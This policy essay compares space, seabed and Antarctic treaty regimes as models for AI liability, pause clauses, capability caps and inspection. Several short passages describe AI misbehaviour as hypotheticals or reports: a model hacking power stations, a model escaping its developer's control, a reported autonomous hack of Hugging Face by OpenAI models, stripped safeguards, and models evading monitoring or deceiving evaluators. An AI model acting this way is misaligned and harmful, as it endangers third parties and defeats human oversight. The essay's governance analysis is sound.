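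A company that wants to explore or mine the Area must first find a sponsoring state, which can refuse. The sponsor issues a certificate in which it confirms its link to the company and accepts the responsibilities of a sponsor under UNCLOS. The company sends the certificate to the ISA with a plan of work. If the ISA's Council approves the plan on the advice of its expert commission, the ISA and the company sign a contract. The company then has obligations to the ISA under the contract and to its sponsor under domestic law.

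In 2010 Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, was sponsoring a company and feared that an accident could cost more than the country could pay. It prompted the ISA's Council to ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) how far a sponsor's liability went. The Chamber answered in an advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

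UNCLOS requires a sponsor to "ensure" that its contractor follows the rules. The Chamber read this as a duty of due diligence, meaning that the sponsor must make its best efforts to secure compliance but does not have to guarantee it. The sponsor must pass laws and take administrative measures to enforce them, and a private agreement with the company is not enough. The standard is higher for riskier activities and can rise as knowledge improves, so a sponsor must keep its rules under review. Sponsors also have duties of their own, such as taking a precautionary approach and making sure that victims of pollution can seek compensation.

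The contractor is liable for the actual amount of any damage it wrongfully causes. If the sponsoring state failed to exercise due diligence, it is liable too, but only for damage that its own failure caused, and the claimant has to prove the connection. The Chamber rejected strict liability for sponsoring states, as well as the argument that they should cover whatever a bankrupt contractor can't pay. It acknowledged that some victims might therefore go uncompensated, and suggested that the ISA consider a trust fund for them.

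Under the Chamber's reading, a government that regulates properly is protected from claims, which gives it a good reason to regulate. A launching state has no such protection, even if it was careful.

### Choosing a small sponsor

A company could respond by looking for an undemanding sponsor. The Chamber warned of sponsoring states "of convenience", alluding to the flags under which many merchant ships sail. It held that rich and poor sponsors owe the same general duty of diligence, although the precautionary approach may demand more of a state with greater scientific and technical capacity. A small state with a handful of mining officials may still struggle to supervise a contractor with many more engineers, and it could not pay for a large accident.

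As a second safeguard, UNCLOS requires two sponsors when a company has the nationality of one state but is under the "effective control" of another state or its nationals. The convention doesn't define effective control. It could mean legal control, which a state has over any company incorporated under its law, or economic control, which belongs to whoever owns the company and makes its decisions. On the economic reading, a subsidiary in Nauru with a Canadian parent would need Canada as a second sponsor. The ISA has in practice accepted the legal reading, which allowed The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, to hold exploration contracts through subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga. The company has since sought American permits instead.

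An AI developer could set up a subsidiary just as easily. A sponsorship treaty for AI would therefore need an economic definition of control, perhaps based on who can order a training run to stop and who holds the weights. It could also require sponsorship from the state where the data centre stands. Developers have less choice about where to train a model than about where to incorporate, because few sites can support a frontier training run. The seabed regime did not need this rule because a mine in the Area is outside any state's territory.

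### One model, four states

Suppose a firm based in state A trains a model in state B, on chips leased from a company in state C. The model later breaks into the control systems of power stations in state D and wrecks equipment worth $10 billion, but the firm has only $2 billion. No treaty covers this case, but one can ask who would be responsible for the damage if states had applied the space or seabed rules to AI.

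Applying the space rules means treating the training run as the launch. B would be a launching state because the run took place on its territory, and D could claim the full $10 billion from B without showing that B was at fault. A would have had to authorise and supervise the firm. A would also be liable for the full sum if it had "procured" the launch, but the convention doesn't settle whether a company's purchase counts as its state's. C would probably owe nothing, since supplying parts does not make a state a launching state, though D might argue that the leased chips amount to a facility. The firm would owe D nothing under the convention, but A or B could recover money from the firm under their own laws.

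Under the seabed rules, A would be the sponsor. The firm would be liable for the whole $10 billion but could pay only $2 billion. D could recover the other $8 billion from A only by proving that A had supervised the firm badly and that this had caused the damage. If A had sensible laws and enforced them, D would bear the loss unless a fund covered it.

| | Space rules | Seabed rules |
|---|---|---|
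| The firm | Owes D nothing directly | Liable for the actual damage |
| A, the firm's home | Authorises and supervises; liable if it "procured" the launch | Sponsors the firm; liable only for damage its own lack of diligence caused |
| B, site of the data centre | Liable in full, without fault | No duty as a sponsor |
| C, source of the chips | Probably not liable | No duty unless it or its nationals control the firm |

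The space rules are much better for D. They would also give B a strong reason to examine what foreign firms do in its data centres, or at least to make them buy insurance. But it would be difficult to get B to sign. Governments accepted unlimited liability in 1972, when launches were few and mostly their own. A country that hosts data centres for foreign developers would be accepting the same liability for models it did not build and may not understand. The seabed rules would be easier to accept, because a government could limit its liability by regulating well.

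Neither system could deal with a global catastrophe, because no government could pay for the damage. In that case, authorisation and supervision matter more than compensation.

### How Washington supervises AI developers

The United States has begun to authorise frontier models without passing a law for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The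 Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Under Article VI, this is a kind of authorisation, since the government has shown that it can keep a model off the market. It is less clearly continuing supervision, because checking a model in the month before its release reveals little about what the developer does afterwards. The White House has gone somewhat further by setting a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The framework would fare badly under the seabed standard, which requires laws and administrative measures and does not accept an agreement with the company instead. Export controls are law, but Congress designed them to stop foreigners from getting sensitive goods, not to make models safe for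 Americans.

Congress has three bills before it that would provide a firmer basis, all of them still pending in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

- **Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act** would set up a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
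- **Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act** also relies on independent organisations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican among its backers, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the company uses them internally or releases them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models that affect third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

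The bills also have to define who needs supervising. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example, at 1.2 × 10²⁶, would be just over that threshold. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have had to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a separate Senate draft included a legal duty of care for AI companies. That draft would also have overridden state AI laws, whereas none of the three December bills would override a stronger state law.

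The MONITOR Act is the closest to a launch licence. Its weakness is that a model may have several moments of danger rather than a single obvious one like a satellite's launch. A developer might run a model internally for months before seeking approval to release it, and in that time the model could escape the developer's control or help build a stronger model. The SAFE AI Act addresses this by requiring tests before internal use. It also comes closest to combining authorisation, continuing supervision and liability, although the liability falls on the developer, as it does in seabed mining. A foreign government whose power stations were wrecked by an American model would still have no treaty claim against the United States.

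### Data centres in orbit

Space law already applies to compute when the chips are on a satellite, as Muhammad Rabeet Ali discusses in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres* (2026). More than fourteen thousand satellites are active, most of which belong to a single company, and companies have proposed orbital data centres of up to a million more. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Environmental politics could reshape the future of orbital data centers* that environmental groups asked US regulators in July 2026 to halt approvals for over a million satellites. The groups could make this request because launching and operating satellites already requires national approval.

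For an orbital data centre, the Outer Space Treaty and its companion conventions require the following:

1. The appropriate state must authorise the company's activities and go on supervising them.
2. A launching state must enter each satellite in its registry and send information about it to the UN, whose register is open to everyone.
3. The launching states must pay if the satellite falls and injures someone or damages property.
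4. States must pay due regard to the interests of others and hold consultations if they expect a planned activity to cause harmful interference.

Article XI also requires states to tell the UN, the public and scientists about the nature, conduct, locations and results of their space activities, as far as is "feasible and practicable". One could read this as a duty to disclose that a satellite is training a frontier model. But the qualification makes it easy for a government to refuse, probably by citing commercial secrecy.

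None of the provisions limits the compute used in a training run or requires anyone to test a model. This greatly weakens Article VI, which requires a government to make sure that its company's activities conform to the treaty, because the treaty contains no rule about AI. A state could license a million satellites, register each one and carefully supervise their orbits without checking what the chips were computing.

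Liability for the model itself is uncertain. The Liability Convention covers damage "caused by" a space object, a phrase written with crashes and collisions in mind. If a model running in orbit sent commands that wrecked a power station, D could argue that the satellite had caused the damage, because the text does not require physical contact. A launching state would reply that a harmful signal is not a falling object, and no claims commission has ruled on the point. D's argument would be much weaker if the company had trained the model in orbit and then sent the weights to a server on the ground. The state of registry has jurisdiction over the satellite, but that jurisdiction does not extend to the copied weights.

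The Lowy Institute's *The cloud is moving into orbit* expects orbital computing to turn space into a contested layer of infrastructure. That could give governments a practical reason to write the missing rules. They could begin by making launch licences conditional on what operators disclose about large training runs.

### Tracing the harm

Under absolute liability, a claimant does not have to prove fault but still has to show whose object did the damage. Canada could do this fairly easily after Cosmos 954 crashed. The Soviet Union had told the UN about the satellite's launch, and its ambassador confirmed on the day of the crash that the satellite had been due to re-enter. One fragment had Cyrillic lettering. A Soviet representative acknowledged the debris in a UN subcommittee in February 1978, and the Soviet embassy did so again in May.

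The evidence for harm by a model can be nearly as good when the developer runs the model on its own servers. The developer's logs may record which account gave the instructions and what the model did. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill, introduced in July 2026, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of dangerous systems. According to the article, the bill cited an autonomous and inadvertent hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, a case with a named developer to hold responsible.

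Identifying the model behind an attack is much harder when someone has downloaded or stolen its weights. An unknown group might take a published model, train it further to remove its safeguards, and run it on rented machines to break into a computer system. The victim of the break-in wouldn't see the model's weights. If investigators seize a copy, they can compare its weights with those of known models, although enough further training makes this less reliable. Without a copy, they may have to guess from the attacker's methods, which could be consistent with several models. If the group instead trained a new model on the published model's answers, the weights may not match at all.

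Even a perfect identification would not settle who caused the harm. The original developer supplied most of the capability, but the group removed the safeguards and chose the target. The Liability Convention avoids this problem by fixing the list of launching states at launch. A treaty could likewise make the state where the model was originally trained liable for every later copy. This rule would be simple and would give states a strong reason to insist on good security. But it would make a government pay for crimes committed by strangers years later, and some governments would respond by banning the publication of weights.

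The seabed rules would be even harder on the victim, who would have to prove both that a particular model did the damage and that poor supervision by its sponsoring state helped cause it. If five published models were equally likely to be the source, the probability that any given state's model did the damage would be only one in five.

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules of proof in such cases. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California ruled on a harmful drug that many companies had sold in identical form. It let victims recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. AI models are not identical, so a model's share of downloads would be a poor guide to the danger it posed.

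The trust fund that the Seabed Disputes Chamber suggested looks more promising. States could charge developers a levy on large training runs and use the money to compensate victims without establishing which model caused the damage. Victims would still have to show that some AI model had caused it. A careful developer would also pay as much as a careless one unless the levy depended on the results of safety audits.

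## Banning or pausing an activity before it becomes profitable

Liability rules deal with harm after it occurs. The Antarctic Treaty parties instead banned mining before any company had opened a mine. Nobody has mined the deep seabed commercially either, though unfinished rules, rather than a ban, have delayed it. In November 2026, the heads of OpenAI proposed similar limits for AI that does not yet exist.

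### From licences to a ban

The Antarctic Treaty does not mention mining. Commercial interest in the continent's minerals grew in the 1970s, and governments worried that an unregulated search could cause environmental and political trouble, according to the Jockey Club Museum of Climate Change's *Environmental Protocol* (2018). After six years of talks, they adopted the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* in Wellington in June 1988.

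The convention would have set up a strict licensing system. Prospectors would only have had to give notice, but nobody could have gone beyond prospecting until a commission of governments had agreed by consensus to open the area. A smaller committee would then have set terms and issued permits, and each operator would have needed a sponsoring state, as seabed mining operators do.

The convention never came into force. All seven states with territorial claims in Antarctica had to join, and on 22 May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign. His government thought it could get stronger protection for the continent, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. Environmental groups had campaigned against the convention, and two ships had spilled oil earlier that year, the *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska and the *Bahía Paraíso* in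 Antarctica. The Australian Treasury also objected, over revenue and subsidies. France came out against the convention in August. Fourteen states had signed by the middle of the year, and The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* (2016) describes the other treaty members as shocked. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade records a final total of 19 signatures and no ratifications.

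The replacement took less than a year to negotiate, in four sessions between November 1990 and October 1991. It was probably quicker because a ban required no agreement on permits or fees, and no company had a mine to close.

### What can happen from 2048

The 1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, known as the Madrid Protocol, came into force in January 1998. Article 7 reads in full: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The ban covers prospecting as well as mining and has no end date. The Antarctic Treaty makes it harder to pass off prospecting as research, even though a geologist and a prospector may collect the same rocks. It requires governments to give advance notice of expeditions and to make scientific results freely available, and a prospector would normally want to keep the results secret.

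Article 25 sets out how the parties can change the ban. Until January 2048, all the Consultative Parties have to agree. After that, a second route opens:

1. Any Consultative Party may request a conference to review the protocol.
2. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties. The majority must include three quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991, which means at least 20 of them.
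3. The amendment takes effect once three quarters of the current Consultative Parties have ratified it, including every one of the original 26.
4. An amendment to the mining ban must include a binding legal regime for mining, with an agreed means of deciding whether any mining is acceptable and under what conditions. The regime must also protect the position of states on both sides of the territorial dispute.
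5. If the amendment has not taken effect within three years of its adoption, any party may give notice of withdrawal and leave the protocol two years later.

The British government's notes to the *Antarctic Act 2013* explain that the parties also need a binding regime to lift the ban before 2048.

The ban does not expire in 2048, though many people believe it does. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) reports that the Consultative Parties passed a resolution against this misconception in 2016. Nothing happens automatically in 2048, not even a review. Each of the 29 Consultative Parties can now veto an amendment. After 2048 the original 26 will still be able to stop one from taking effect, and only the three that gained a vote later will lose their veto.

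The withdrawal clause is the weaker part. Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* criticizes diplomats who celebrate the ban without mentioning that it is not immune to pressure. Before a state could leave, a conference would have to adopt an amendment, which seven of the original 26 states could block. If a conference did adopt one during 2048, the first state could be out in 2053. The clause seems to be a compromise with Washington. Green Left's *U.S. targets last wilderness*, from an Australian campaigning newspaper, reported in 1991 that the United States had blocked a draft that June and proposed letting any country withdraw on two years' notice. The final text kept the two years' notice but required a vote and a three-year wait first.

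### Delay on the seabed

The 1994 seabed agreement protects would-be miners from a regulator that never finishes its rules. If a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract asks the ISA to complete the rules, the Council has two years to do so. If it misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application even if the rules are unfinished.

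Nauru invoked this clause in June 2021 for Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of The Metals Company. The deadline passed in July 2023 with the rules incomplete. Governments disagreed over whether the clause obliged the Council to approve an application or only to consider one. The Council declared in 2023 that nobody should mine commercially before the rules were in place, but it could not delete the clause, and an application could still test it. The company has not filed an application, and since 2025 it has sought permits under American law.

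Some governments want a longer delay. Palau, Fiji and Samoa formed an alliance for a moratorium in 2022, and by the end of July 2026 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted 46 countries in favour of a moratorium or precautionary pause. They argue that scientists know too little about deep-sea ecosystems to judge the damage. They are far from a majority of the ISA's members, and their call has no legal force, but they have benefited from the slow negotiations. The ISA has been drafting the mining code since 2014, and the Council will not resume the talks until March 2027, according to Mongabay.

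Delay has discouraged investment. Many contractors reported spending much less on exploration than they had planned, and blamed the missing rules. This keeps the industry small, so less money would be lost under a permanent ban. But the delay also gave The Metals Company a reason to look for another regulator.

If governments fail to agree, the Antarctic mining ban stays in place, whereas on the seabed a deadlock can give a company a claim to provisional approval. Anyone drafting a pause on AI would have to decide whether a deadlock should keep the pause in place or give companies a similar claim, and that choice could matter more than the length of the pause.

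### Four conditions that made restraint cheap

Governments could ban Antarctic mining at little cost because there was no industry, nobody expected much profit soon, a mine would have been easy to see, and few states could have built one. Only the last condition clearly holds for frontier AI, which few states can build.

| | Antarctic mining, 1991 | Seabed mining, 2026 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
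| Working industry | None | Exploration only | Yes |
| Expected profit | Low | Disputed | Very high |
| Visibility | High | High | High for large data centres, low for what they compute |
| Capable states | Few | Few | Few, mainly the United States and China |

Frontier AI already involves far more money than the activities that commons treaties banned or paused before they became profitable. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta reported roughly $400 billion of combined capital spending in 2025, much of it on data centres and chips for AI. Governments have also committed to growth. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that on 29 September 2026 President Trump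 and leading AI companies announced voluntary safety standards, including independent audits, while Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres.

Frontier AI development is becoming harder to observe. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that frontier AI laws largely assume progress comes from scaling up pretraining, the first phase of training. Developers have since turned to other methods. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* reports that pretraining accounted for 90–99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and that compute has become a less reliable guide to capability.

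*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December 2026 disclosure by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those models would have fallen below the threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. At the speed assumed earlier, 30,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three months. Housing that many chips takes a large building, but the United States has many buildings of that kind, and most are used for ordinary work.

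The small number of states capable of developing frontier AI is an advantage. An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly every frontier developer, whereas the Madrid Protocol needed 26 ratifications. But the two governments are rivals, and each would worry about what the other was doing in its data centres.

Unlike Antarctic mining, AI has an industry in which many people ask for restraint. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down, should that become necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub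 Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). A developer that stops alone loses customers and staff to the others, so it may sincerely want a common limit and still refuse to go first. A treaty could solve that problem, but the limit would still be expensive, and companies that support a pause in principle may not support one that applies to their next model.

### A pause without an end date

A clause for AI modelled on Article 25 might bar parties from allowing the training of a model beyond a stated limit until a binding regime is in force. That regime would have to include an agreed means of deciding whether such training is acceptable and under what conditions.

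The Antarctic lock has a clear advantage over a pause of fixed length. During a six-month pause, developers can buy chips and prepare data, then start the postponed training run the day the pause ends. Under the lock, they would do better to put some of that effort into the safeguards, because nothing else would end the pause.

But Article 25 requires governments to agree on a way of deciding about mining, not to show that mining is safe. Governments in a hurry could satisfy an AI version by setting up a weak committee. A stricter clause would name the required safeguards, such as a reliable way for evaluators to detect when a model is trying to deceive them. Each safeguard would then need a test, and there may be no test that a sceptical government would accept. The research is not advanced enough to make this a formality. Pachocki wrote in September that no developer had solved alignment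 and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The voting rule would also need to change. If every party had a veto, a country that was behind could keep the pause in place while it caught up on chips, whether or not the safeguards were ready. A three-quarters majority rule would prevent this, but neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a rule under which others could outvote it.

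The pace of AI development is a further difficulty. Leaving the Madrid Protocol takes at least five years from the adoption of an amendment, which is longer than the period from the launch of ChatGPT to the end of 2026. Mineral deposits also stay the same while governments negotiate, whereas AI training methods improve. The compute caps in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, for example, would need regular tightening as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

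An AI ban could not simply copy the research exception in the Antarctic mining ban. Taking samples is a separate activity from running a mine, but a frontier training run is an experiment that also makes the product. An exception would have to be limited to small models or to safety work, and developers would dispute what counts as safety.

### Perplexity as the limit

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argued that developers needed shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind.

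The requirement to have safeguards first resembles the lock in Article 25. But the proposal is addressed to companies and has no legal force. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Madrid Protocol settles the first question by prohibiting all mining, and it relies on inspection and arbitration for much of the rest.

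OpenAI suggested perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i, then over N tokens

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so the predictor's progress is what to track. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, even though they would help competitors. Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute as a measure of that progress. If a better method lets a developer train an equally good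 predictor with half the chips, the compute figure halves but the perplexity stays the same.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures in return, but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss.

The first is that it misses reinforcement learning, the phase of practice on tasks that follows pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI models by their loss and by Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests:

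| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. A model with low loss has at least a certain level of ability, but a model with higher loss may have it too.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. The third objection is that if a limit covers only pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that a model will depart from what people intended. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, says that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training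 and has some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much AI would still progress under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen 52 percent as fast as at the frontier, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading developers, two years under a cap would yield about one year's progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers, particularly because a cap would push every developer towards methods it didn't restrict. A cap on perplexity would therefore slow AI progress but would not work as a ban.

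The first objection seems right for the models in the table, but they date from 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI was making most of its progress after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, so a cap might constrain developers more now. Mowshowitz also says that scores are hard to compare between companies because they depend on the training data and on how a developer divides text into tokens. An agency could test models on its own secret text and measure the error per character, but that would not stop a developer from deliberately making a model predict badly.

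Pachocki also suggested using other measurements alongside loss, which narrows the disagreement. Kaplan would add the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies to check the figures. These measures relate more directly to the danger than loss does. But developers can calculate loss during a training run, before there is a finished model to test. A treaty meant to stop a model from being built needs at least one measure that is available that early.

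### Whether it is too late

The best argument that it is too late for an Antarctic-style ban on AI is that a state could break one quickly. A country that abandoned the Madrid Protocol would have to find a mineral deposit, ship in equipment and build a port, all in full view of other countries, whereas one that abandoned an AI ban would already have the chips, the engineers and the previous generation of models, and could start a forbidden training run within days. Its rivals would know this and would keep their own teams ready. Unlike the Antarctic ban, an AI ban would also have to withstand pressure from companies with enormous debts and from customers who rely on them.

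Supporters of a limit can reply that governments could prohibit only superintelligence and leave current models on the market, just as the Madrid Protocol left the research stations open. Superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly every intellectual field, does not yet exist, so nobody earns money from selling it. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* treats it as something still to come and says that nobody should deploy it without being able to align and control it.

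This reply deals with the loss of existing revenue, but not with the loss of expected profit. Investors are paying for data centres partly because they expect much more capable models, so a credible ban on those models would reduce the value of the data centres already built. Such a ban would also leave a violator with everything it already had.

The reply also assumes that the boundary is easy to draw. A mine is easy to tell from a research station, but the training run that produces superintelligence may look much like the one before it. The term itself is also used loosely. The White House accord that six companies signed in September has "super intelligence" in its title but uses it to mean AI in general, as *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains. Because the available measures are poor, a treaty would need a measurable limit set well below the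 point of danger. The lower governments set it, the sooner it would cover a model that some company was about to sell.

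## Inspection of bases, mines and data centres

A country that agreed to limit its AI training would want to know whether its rivals were complying. All three commons regimes provide for inspection, but only the Antarctic one has a long record of carrying it out. Its observers look for things that stay in place, such as buildings and equipment. An AI inspector would also have to find out what a computer had been used for before the visit.

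### Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty

Under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty, each Consultative Party may appoint observers from among its own nationals and must give their names to the other Consultative Parties. The 29 parties without a vote cannot appoint observers. Observers may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time and inspect all stations, installations and equipment, as well as ships and aircraft wherever these load or unload. They don't need permission or a suspected violation to do so. Any Consultative Party may also inspect from the air.

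Article VIII of the Antarctic Treaty keeps observers under the jurisdiction of their own country while they carry out inspections. The government that runs a station therefore cannot arrest them for what they do during an inspection.

Governments must also give advance notice of every expedition by their ships or nationals or from their territory, the stations they occupy, and any military personnel or equipment they intend to bring. Observers can then compare what they find with what the governments declared.

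The observers' reports go to the Consultative Parties. If two governments disagree about whether something breaks the treaty, they must consult each other, and they can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both agree. The treaty contains no penalties.

### Six decades of visits

The Antarctic Treaty's secretariat had recorded 60 inspections by early 2024, according to *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action* (2024), an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. The total seems to leave out Australia's December 2023 inspection of two stations and a supply ship, which the Australian Antarctic Division lists. The United States carried out another inspection in January 2026. Inspections have averaged about one a year since 1961, on a continent that now has around 80 stations. However, one inspection can cover many sites, and Britain's eight covered 138.

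New Zealand carried out the first inspections under the Antarctic Treaty in 1963, visiting two American stations. The following year the United States inspected several countries' stations, including two Soviet ones, and published the results. Secretary of State Dean Rusk reminded the American team that every country active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative. The treaty's American negotiator had told the Senate that inspections would be useful practice for later arms control agreements. By starting early and with its allies, the United States made inspections look routine rather than accusatory.

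Few countries use the right often. The United States has carried out the most inspections, 16 or 17 depending on the count. China has carried out two, in 1990 and 2015, and Russia has taken part in only two, both jointly with the United States in 2012. Countries with territorial claims mostly inspect stations in their own sector. All of Argentina's and Chile's inspections took place in areas they claim, as did six of Britain's eight.

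The treaty requires no warning beyond the observers' names, but stations usually get some. For its 2020 inspection, the United States sent the names in December 2019 without the destinations, then told three stations about 36 hours before the team reached the first of them. William Muntean, who led the team and wrote the CSIS article, describes this notice as a courtesy that reduces disruption and the risk of a transport emergency. Press and McGee also attribute the usual notice to safety. New Zealand claims the area where the three stations stand, but the Americans did not tell it they were coming.

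Transport is the main expense in Antarctic inspections. In 2011 three Australian inspectors flew about 4,940 kilometres over eight days to reach their sites (Australian Antarctic Division, *Oates Land to inland*). On one tour of stations and tourist ships, each stop took only four to six hours. France told a 2017 review that logistics could prevent some governments from carrying out inspections, particularly those without their own ships and aircraft. The review, the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica*, recorded positive experiences with joint inspections, in which governments share the cost. It also noted that the Consultative Parties had never used their power under the Madrid Protocol to appoint observers collectively.

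Some sites go decades without an inspection. The 2017 review listed about two dozen that nobody had ever inspected. Most were small or seasonal, and Australia argued that inspectors with limited money should concentrate on large stations. But the list also included China's Kunlun station, high on the ice sheet, and Russia's year-round Progress station, which opened in 1989. No observers entered Russia's Molodezhnaya station between 1983 and 2020, although Australians observed it from the air in 2010.

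A critical inspection report has little direct effect. Several governments told the 2017 review that an inspector's recommendations are not binding, and Argentina added that they express only the opinion of the country that sent the inspector. Publicity can still help. In 2020 the American team found no weapons and no breaches of the rule on peaceful use, but it "strongly encouraged" China to finish the environmental evaluation of the station it was building, which China did in October 2021. Australian inspectors visited six stations in the same season as the American inspection and said that nobody had denied them access to any area.

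The reporting duty has worked less well than the inspections. Only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties filed their annual report in each of the ten years to 2023, and China filed none between 2017 and 2022, though it later supplied some. Hardly any government reports its military personnel and equipment, which the treaty expressly requires. In May 2026 the parties adopted a resolution asking governments to redouble their efforts, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

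These gaps matter less in Antarctica than they would elsewhere, because a military base there would take years to build and supply and would still be there when the next inspectors arrived. Satellites would probably have photographed it before then. One visit every ten or twenty years therefore gives some protection against the building of a base, but it would give almost none against a breach that lasted a week.

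### The Moon and the seabed

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty extends a weaker form of the Antarctic Treaty's inspection right to the Moon and other celestial bodies. Parties must open their stations, equipment and vehicles there to representatives of other parties "on a basis of reciprocity", which presumably means a government that refuses visitors can't insist on visiting others. Visitors must give reasonable notice so that both sides can consult about safety and avoid disrupting work. Nobody has used Article XII, because no country has built a station on the Moon.

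Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty does not cover satellites. The treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit but gives no one the right to inspect a suspicious spacecraft there, so governments rely on telescopes, radar and intelligence. Foreign observers would also have no right to inspect a data centre in orbit.

The Seabed Arms Control Treaty of 1971, which is separate from the mining regime, bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. Its verification article, Article III, works in stages:

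1. Any party may observe what others do on the seabed, as long as it doesn't interfere.
2. If it still has reasonable doubts, it consults the government responsible.
3. If consultation does not remove the doubts, it notifies the other parties, and those concerned cooperate on further steps, which may include inspecting the object.
4. If a serious question remains, it may go to the UN Security Council.

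A government that suspects a violation starts by observing, and can inspect only if the suspected government cooperates. Few countries could have reached an object on the deep seabed in 1971, so Article III also allows a party to ask others for help. The last stage, referral to the Security Council, is of little use against the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France, because each can veto a resolution.

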